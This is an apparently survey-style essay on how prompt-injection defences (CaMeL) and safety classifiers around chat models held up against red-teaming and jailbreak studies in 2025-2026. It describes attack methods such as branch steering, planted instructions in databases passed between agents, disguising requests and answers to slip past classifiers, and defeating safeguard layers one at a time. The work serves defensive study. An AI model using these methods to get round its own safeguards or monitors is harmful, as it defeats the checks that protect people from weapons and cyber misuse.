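CaMeL protects the sequence of actions and, through its policies, the values that go into them, but it does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If the user asks for a summary of a contract in which someone has hidden text, the summary may give the wrong price. The program would still run as planned and the policy would still allow the assistant to show the summary, so the user could make a bad decision based on the wrong price.

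A false summary can also trick the user into leaking private data. Willison described a planted instruction that makes the model scramble the data and persuade the user to paste it into a website in return for an amusing picture. The model takes no forbidden action because the user sends the data. Links and images can leak data too. An image's address can contain private data, and displaying the image sends that address to the attacker's server. Willison proposed a list of approved destinations, which would block such images but would not stop the model from persuading the user to paste the data into a website.

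An attacker can also manipulate which branch a program takes, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner wrote a branch for closing the cookie notices that many websites show. When they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the quarantined model reported finding one, and the program followed the planned branch, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy is little help here because a click, unlike an instruction to send an email, has no fixed meaning. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the location. They also built attacks that exposed the limits of each check.

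The same thing can happen with ordinary tools. A plan might send a report to the legal department if an email sounds urgent and to a contractor if it doesn't. Both addresses come from the user, so both carry trusted labels, but the email's author decides which one receives the report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this case formally and finds that labels which follow only data are not enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, is meant to close this gap.

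*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the change never runs, and CaMeL leaves the value labelled as trusted, even though it reveals something about the email and the email's author controlled it. The interpreter's developers can fix this flaw, but it shows that even a small, readable checker needs a proof, or at least a careful search for such cases.

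The protection can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the others. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The first two programs ran normally. Then the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their larger test worked this way.

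Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, and has the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This reduced successful attacks to zero on all five models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The remedy resembles the one for SQL injection, applied wherever one agent calls another.

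CaMeL depends on people to write good security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds a widely used cloud permissions system hard to understand, and doubts that ordinary users will manage better. A loose policy lets an attacker's request through, while a strict one asks for approval so often that users start clicking "OK" without reading. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems and write that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

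Some rules are also hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL checks each action separately against its policies, when the program reaches it. A security team might require that every incident ticket be closed or passed on before the assistant finishes, but no single action breaks that rule. Their extension translates the plan into a simplified model of everything it could do and checks that model against such rules before the first action. If the plan fails the check, the planner gets a description of the problem and can write a new plan. The check can reject safe plans, because the model includes loop repetitions that would never happen.

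Ng and colleagues point out that when a written rule fails, people can usually see the violation and correct the rule within hours, whereas a flaw introduced by training may go unnoticed. They conclude that the software around an agent should handle safety. Their examples support this best for actions such as deleting a database, where a permission check could have stopped the agent whatever its training.

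None of these designs protects against the user. CaMeL's planner treats the user's request as trusted and writes a program to carry it out. If an honest user pastes in a hostile document, the planner reads it as part of the request, so trusted and untrusted text are already mixed before the program starts. A user who wants help with a crime doesn't need an injection. The policies can still keep that user out of other people's files, but when the text of the answer is itself harmful, the labels show only that the user asked for it and may read it.

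## 2025 to 2026: classifiers around the model

No permission check can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, so the system has to recognize the request or the answer as harmful. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's most common way of deploying Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied entirely on the model's safety training for this. For the most serious kinds of misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved much of this work to safety classifiers, which can block a request or cut off an answer.

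A classifier has a simpler task than a chat model because it doesn't have to help users. Wei and colleagues traced many jailbreaks to the conflict between helping users and refusing them. A classifier can also check the whole answer as the model writes it, whereas trained refusals depend heavily on its first few words.

### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their main goal was to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an amateur would need detailed, correct help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so only a jailbreak that works reliably across the whole subject would provide that help.

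They built the classifiers in five steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, then wrote answers to them.
3. Other programs multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers added a large stock of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like.
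4. They fine-tuned a language model on this material to classify prompts. It also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the chat model.
5. They fine-tuned another model to score answers. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful.

If $y_1,\dots,y_t$ are the tokens written so far and $\tau$ is a threshold the developer picks, the system stops the answer as soon as

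$$\max_{s\le t}\;P(\text{complete answer is harmful}\mid y_1,\dots,y_s)>\tau.$$

The formula uses the highest score so far because the system can't resume an answer it has cut off. Lowering $\tau$ catches more harmful answers and interrupts more harmless ones.

### Red-teaming the classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

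None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. One had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error violated Anderson's first requirement, that the system must always invoke the check, and was unrelated to how well the classifier recognized harm.

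Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6. If a weapon took ten steps, each requiring a detailed answer, the attacker would succeed with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This holds only if the steps are independent and the attacker cannot fill gaps from a textbook or another model. The argument is therefore strongest for amateurs, since an expert who is missing one step might need only a partial jailbreak.

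The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against Claude with different protections. Without safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had written their prompts for a safety-trained Claude, which makes the training look weaker than it would against cruder attempts, but they had also written them to get past the classifiers.

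The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and tested them on thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, all of which had worked on a model without safety training. Against Claude's own training, 86% of these succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut that to below 5%. The share of real conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000, though refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. Running the system took 23.7% more computing. The low rate of wrong refusals was therefore measured on a different version of the system from the one that people had attacked for thousands of hours.

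In February 2025, a public challenge let many more people test the method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

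The rules favoured the attackers in two ways. They could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, one week and a modest prize were enough to produce a universal jailbreak, though the classifiers had made one much harder to find.

### The 2026 successor

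*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which never saw the question, did not flag it.

These attacks also reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, so an attacker who relies on them may get a wrong recipe. But the loss varied a lot, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

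Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they turned to a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap one can afford false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. It cost about a third as much as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic. For each exchange, the average cost relative to running the better classifier on everything was therefore

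$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.43.$$

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of Claude's own activations that gives a harm score at each token. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

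The table compares the four systems they tested with human attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
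| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing overhead. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% extra computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when the new system is compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of the old design.

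The gain in robustness is harder to establish from so few successful attacks. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Paid attackers had found none for the cascade either, but experts working outside that programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

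### GPT-5.6 and its layers

OpenAI built a longer series of checks for the GPT-5.6 models, which it released in July 2026. The checks focus on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The conversation, inside the model itself | Refuse |
| Activation classifiers (Sol and Terra only) | The model's activations while it writes | Pause the answer until another check decides |
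| Topic classifiers | Every message | Pass biology and cybersecurity content on for closer reading |
| Safety reasoner, a model that applies a written list of threats | Content that an earlier check flagged | Block the answer |
| Account review | Patterns across a user's conversations | Restrict, suspend or ban the account |

OpenAI also keeps some risky but legitimate help for vetted researchers and security teams, who apply for access.

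OpenAI tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks without the safeguards it uses in production, and says that this "measures one layer of robustness". GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on that test as its recent predecessors. In biology, its training had become slightly more permissive. The share of acceptable responses to prompts about the most severe misuse fell from 95.8% with GPT-5.5 to 94.3%, while wrong refusals of harmless advanced questions fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI does not say that it accepted more risk in the model because it had other safeguards, but a company that relied on refusals alone would find that tradeoff much harder to justify.

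The other layers also have drawbacks. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models, but that they also hinder some legitimate users. It lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, close to the 83.6% it solved without one, so the attack barely reduced its skill. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% under the same jailbreak, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the defences against it. The drop from 83% to 10% measures the effect of the safeguards before OpenAI adapted them to this attack. The final 0% shows only that the patch stopped this particular jailbreak.

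### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of harmful requests. The share that gets through all of them is

$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B),$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the events that each layer misses the request. If the misses are independent, this is $0.1\times0.1\times0.1$, or 0.1%. If whatever fools one layer fools them all, the last two factors are 1 and 10% gets through, so the extra layers add nothing.

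Most real systems fall somewhere in between. For two layers that each miss a share $p$, with correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.1$, this is 1% when $\rho=0$ and 5.5% when $\rho=0.5$. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the leak, to 1.9%.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures suggests that its monitor often misses the same examples whether it judges prompts or answers. On a hard set of biology examples, the monitor caught 87.7% when it judged prompts, 89.7% when it judged answers and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that at least one judgement caught the example, independent misses would leave about 1.3% uncaught (12.3% of 10.3%). The reported figure is 5.2%, four times as much. In cybersecurity, independent misses would leave 5.1% uncaught, but the reported figure is 19.4%, barely below the 20.2%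 that the check on answers missed by itself. This overlap isn't surprising, because the same monitor makes both judgements.

Developers can try to make layers fail on different attacks. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also blocked more attacks than combining that classifier with an even smaller one.

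All of these correlations come from existing prompts, but an attacker can write new ones. Independent layers multiply the attacker's work only if the attacker can't defeat them one at a time. For example, a thief opening a combination lock with three dials of ten digits each may have to try 1,000 combinations if he learns only whether the lock opened. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough.

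McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), from FAR.AI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested this in *STACK*. They built an open copy of the kind of system the companies use, with classifiers on the input and output of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tuned it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most products could be. On a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, the best ordinary attack never succeeded, but an attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded on 71%. When the team prepared its attack on a different system and had no feedback about which layer was blocking it, the attack still succeeded on 33%.

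The layers gave some protection, because the staged attack worked less well than an ordinary attack did on the model without classifiers. The classifiers tested were weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they checked answers only once they were finished. McKenzie and colleagues say that the version of the attack developed on other systems would fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. However, they found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. Because an attacker who can tell which layer refused a request can defeat the layers one by one, they advise developers to make every refusal look the same. They also advise against publishing close relatives of the classifiers, which attackers could practise on.

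They also kept the user's message away from their output classifier, so that text that fooled the input classifier could not directly fool the output classifier too. Anthropic's exchange classifier does receive the question, because a classifier that sees only the answer may not recognize a disguised one. However, this also exposes the classifier to text written by the attacker.

The best evidence on the classifiers that companies use comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). The team, also from UK AISI, built an automated attack whose only feedback from each query is whether the system blocked it. In November 2025, they ran it against the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against GPT-5's input classifier. It produced universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on both, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Anthropic's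 month-long trial of its new system on real traffic began in December, so the result doesn't show how well that system would have resisted the attack.

Davies and colleagues used the automated attack only against the classifiers. They got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The paper adds that human attackers have routinely evaded safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers. So in these two products, safety training was a much weaker layer than the classifiers.

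The results of the two studies fall somewhere between the cases in the arithmetic. Against people who try old jailbreaks, layers built differently multiply their protection to some extent. For a capable attacker who can work on each layer separately, the difficulties add up instead, and the hardest layer accounts for most of the total. In each study, one prompt eventually passed every check, but only because someone had built it to defeat each of them.

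### Has the problem only moved?

The objection that developers have just moved the problem is partly right, because a classifier is also a trained network. Training lowers its average loss over examples but guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody thought of. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues usually beat classifiers too. Nobody can inspect a classifier well enough to show that it catches everything, so it fails Anderson's third requirement just as safety training does. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop its attack, because the attack is a general method for finding weaknesses.

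The separation still changes what the attacker has to do. A chat model's reply to a failed jailbreak can hint at what to change, while a classifier may reveal only whether it blocked the query. Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, but the companies had agreed not to ban the accounts. If, hypothetically, a classifier flagged half of 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. Both the paper and UK AISI therefore recommend monitoring for patterns across many queries.

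This kind of monitoring is much better at catching people searching for a universal jailbreak than people using a finished one. Most people cannot currently carry out such a search. Davies and colleagues took months to develop their method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with their help.

A separate classifier is also easier to adjust than a chat model, where every change to refusals risks changing the answers to other requests. The developer can cover a new danger by adding a category to the written rules, generating new examples and retraining. The developer can also set the threshold stricter than the known attacks require, and check on real traffic how many harmless requests that would block.

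Classifier size remains a difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted attacks better, which fits the proofs that a filter much weaker than its model can miss hidden requests. A probe may avoid part of this problem because it reads activations the large model produces as it interprets a request, so it doesn't have to decode the request itself. Anthropic thinks these activations are also harder to manipulate than the final answer, but McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which attackers evaded activation monitors.

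All these advantages depend on the developer running the model and on the forbidden subject being narrow. Few people need help purifying restricted chemicals, so a strict threshold inconveniences few users. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. In cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests overlap much more, OpenAI's monitor caught only 80.6% of its hard examples, and the company partly bases what it allows on who the user is.

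## 2026: how frontier systems fared in independent tests

A company that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the grader and the definition of success. In 2026, two outside groups tested leading commercial systems and seemed to disagree about GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reported at launch. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after launch and found no universal jailbreak. Both groups attacked complete systems with their classifiers running, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety training.

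### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's testers try to find out what a skilled attacker could do. Davies summarized two years of his team's testing in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave soon after the release of GPT-5. The team looks for universal jailbreaks and had found one for every model it tried, but the work had become slower. One model took about 10 minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours.

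Davies calls time a rough measure, and these two times may not be fully comparable. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, but presumably spent the seven hours finding a new one.

Davies also reported that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks in a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that makes red-teaming tools. The published summary of his talk gives an $R^2$ of 0.097, so capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance between models. This offers little support for the hope, current since 2023, that models would resist jailbreaks once they became clever enough to see what an attacker was doing. The measure of capability was a science test that Davies called flawed, and a comparison between models can't control for their developers' spending on safeguards. Still, a fortyfold rise in attack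 time within six months is much larger than the contest's trend would predict. Davies attributes it to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training.

In 2026, UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. For GPT-5.6, they worked in rounds with OpenAI, which changed the system in response to the jailbreaks they reported. According to OpenAI, the testers had the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that judges flagged content, and the classifiers' labels as they attacked, none of which real attackers would have.

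The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. Some of their jailbreaks kept working through long autonomous tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of turns. If a jailbreak lasts for the whole task, the attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each turn.

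OpenAI said at launch that it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers consistently find more. It also argues that most researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. UK AISI did have one, so its results are for a system whose developer heard about each successful attack directly from the testers.

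### Sixty-seven known techniques

FAR.AI tested systems against much less skilled attackers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 67 techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups. Of these, 23 are ways to frame a harmful request, 21 add context or pressure, 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are follow-up messages. The team wrote its own versions because companies patch prompts that circulate widely.

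These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 that seemed likely to work. In both sets, the 23 framings appeared about equally often.

The team tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that specialists had reviewed, and half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. To save money, the team screened each combination in three stages:

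1. The combination had to work on at least four of eight requests from a domain.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests from the same domain.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, or 75%.

Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it passed all three stages in at least one domain.

| System | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
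|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and nearly half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model. The $14,000 floor comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also reports that an attacker interested only in cyber could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $24.

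Many universal combinations could exist despite the zeros. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

The graders also made the test harder for attackers. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders, all of which had to agree that an attack had worked, and compared the outcome with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If these error rates held for every attack, a jailbreak would have had to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%:

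$$0.98\times0.764+0.02\times0.023\approx0.75.$$

An attack that actually worked 90% of the time would have scored about 69% and would not have counted as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a total of zero does not rule out an attack that works most of the time.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. His point about severity is fair, since Timm and colleagues required specific, usable-looking instructions but did not check whether they were correct, and the specialists disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. The graders also made somewhat more false identifications on Gemini than on other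 models, but 231 universal jailbreaks from one person's 500 guesses are far too many to attribute to grading errors. Shah's reply also does not explain why two competitors withstood all of the same attacks.

FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this comparison. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A system that fails lacks protection that other companies already have in production, though passing doesn't make a system secure. FAR.AI hopes governments will use the standard when they buy AI systems or decide which ones need closer testing.

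The organization also argues that an attacker who fails on one model will try another, so the least protected model within reach determines much of the risk. This is convincing when that model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, but otherwise strong safeguards on the most capable model still prevent some misuse.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed the other

OpenAI also hired four private organizations to attack GPT-5.6, which makes four tests of the system with rather different rules.

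| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacker | Access | Budget | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Experts who adapt | Policies, classifier labels and the judging model's reasoning | Several rounds; often hours per jailbreak | A reusable cyber jailbreak; no percentage published | Found in every round |
| Four private organizations | People and programs that adapt | Classifier labels and the judging model's reasoning | More than a month | Forbidden output on several examples, then longer cyber tests | OpenAI says it fixed all findings before launch |
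| FAR.AI, random | Program that combines known techniques | Public service for developers | 1,000 combinations | 75% of a domain's requests | None found |
| FAR.AI, expert-chosen | One red-teamer who chooses in advance | Public service for developers | 500 combinations | 75% of a domain's requests | None found |

The biggest difference between the FAR.AI and UK AISI tests is that only UK AISI's attackers could learn from failed attempts. Its experts could see after each attempt which check had caught them, and change only what was necessary. In FAR.AI's test, even the 1,500th combination used nothing learned from earlier ones. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them against every model and request would cost too much. The excluded attacks included UK AISI's own automated method, which had broken GPT-5's input classifier in 2025.

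UK AISI and FAR.AI also tested different versions of GPT-5.6. UK AISI broke earlier versions. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, after its July 9 release and after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI and the private organizations had reported. These repairs alone are unlikely to explain the gap in results, because UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of the same kind.

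The two groups also made different requests. FAR.AI sent a single chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and judged the written answer. UK AISI also had the model carry out long hacking tasks, where each step can look like ordinary security work. OpenAI permits much of that work, so its classifiers can't be as strict about hacking as they are about chemical weapons. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's testing mentions universal jailbreaks only for cyber, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6's biology safeguards were equally weak.

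Nobody has run the experiments that would show how much each of these differences contributes. One such experiment would give UK AISI's testers only the public service and measure how many more hours they need. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that developers and testers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

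The figure of $14,000 is easy to misread for the same reason. It estimates what an attacker would spend by drawing combinations at random with FAR.AI's tools, and it does not estimate the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol by any means. Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and needs ten hours. The jailbreak then costs $2,000, although the system would still be rated above $14,000. (The rate and the hours are invented, and an expert without UK AISI's access might need far longer.)

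Someone deciding whether to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards as a trust boundary should give more weight to UK AISI's result than to FAR.AI's. The bank's check on account holders works even against a customer who has read the source code, but a safeguard that fails within hours once the attacker can see how it responds depends partly on the attacker's ignorance. Such a safeguard is still useful in practice, since most people who misuse a chatbot will never see a classifier's label, and many will only copy what they find online. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that copying public techniques, or combining them blindly, no longer achieves much against the two strongest systems.

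### What the results imply about training alone

When an attack failed, Timm and colleagues could not tell whether the model's training or a classifier around the model had stopped it. They credit the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with its ChatGPT Agent that July. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic and OpenAI also improved their models' training during that year, which may have contributed.

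In the team's preliminary tests, every model refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests when no jailbreak was used. When asked whether the requests were harmful, every model said that almost all of them were. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore seem able to recognize the harm in a plain request, but a suitable combination of known techniques still got them to answer. Safety training had failed in the same way in 2023.

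Davies's talk comes closest to separating the effect of training from that of the other layers. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for the narrow range of biology requests that its developer had worked hardest to block, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's weights were identical in both cases, so general safety training cannot explain the difference. The extra protection came from work aimed at biology, which could include additional training as well as classifiers. On subjects without such work, ordinary refusal training probably delays an expert by about 10 minutes.

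The leaderboard has a similar pattern. The red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, xAI's previous model, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer can evidently make a model harder to jailbreak on one subject without doing so on the others, so buyers need to know which subjects a claim of jailbreak resistance covers.

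Timm and colleagues make five recommendations. Only one is to improve safety training, by making the model rank the developer's instructions more firmly above the user's. Three would add checks beyond the model's own refusals: monitors on its reasoning, detectors on its activations, and independent filters on its inputs and outputs. The fifth is to test combinations of jailbreaks instead of single ones.

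### GPT-6 Astra

FAR.AI ran these tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from OpenAI and from outside testers. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, so a successful jailbreak of Astra could do more damage than a jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

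OpenAI first tested Astra without its production safeguards. Attacker models wrote prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused a large share of the prompts. In another test, attackers could probe the model, read its answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, and found that it did better than earlier models.

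| Measure | What the testers attacked or questioned | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to the most severe biology prompts (OpenAI) | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless advanced biology questions not refused (OpenAI) | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Refusals of biology requests that the system should refuse (SecureBio) | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |
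| Prompt injections that succeed within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | Model with safeguards | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first row is good evidence that better training can make a model refuse more reliably. The share of unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrong refusals rose by about one percentage point. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training against jailbreaks, but it chose the attackers and prompts itself.

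The biosecurity organization SecureBio was stricter. Even with its safeguards on, Astra gave substantive answers to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Part of this gap may be a disagreement about which answers are too risky to give, because SecureBio noted in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives can vary widely in risk.

In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside text, Astra resisted 99.79% of attack queries. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, and the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference in results.

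Four private organizations also attacked Astra together with its safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. For cybersecurity, a jailbreak had to get help that the policy forbids and leave the model able to do well on an exploit-writing benchmark. The result is better than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, in which private organizations found weaknesses, but the criteria differed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak initially had to produce forbidden output on several examples, and the longer benchmarks were used to rank the findings.

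OpenAI searched for jailbreaks itself, with access to Astra's reasoning and the internal policies, and found new ones that got the model to help write exploits. The company fixed those and continues to test the fixes. It thinks any deep learning model likely has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them hard to find.

### When nobody is attacking the model

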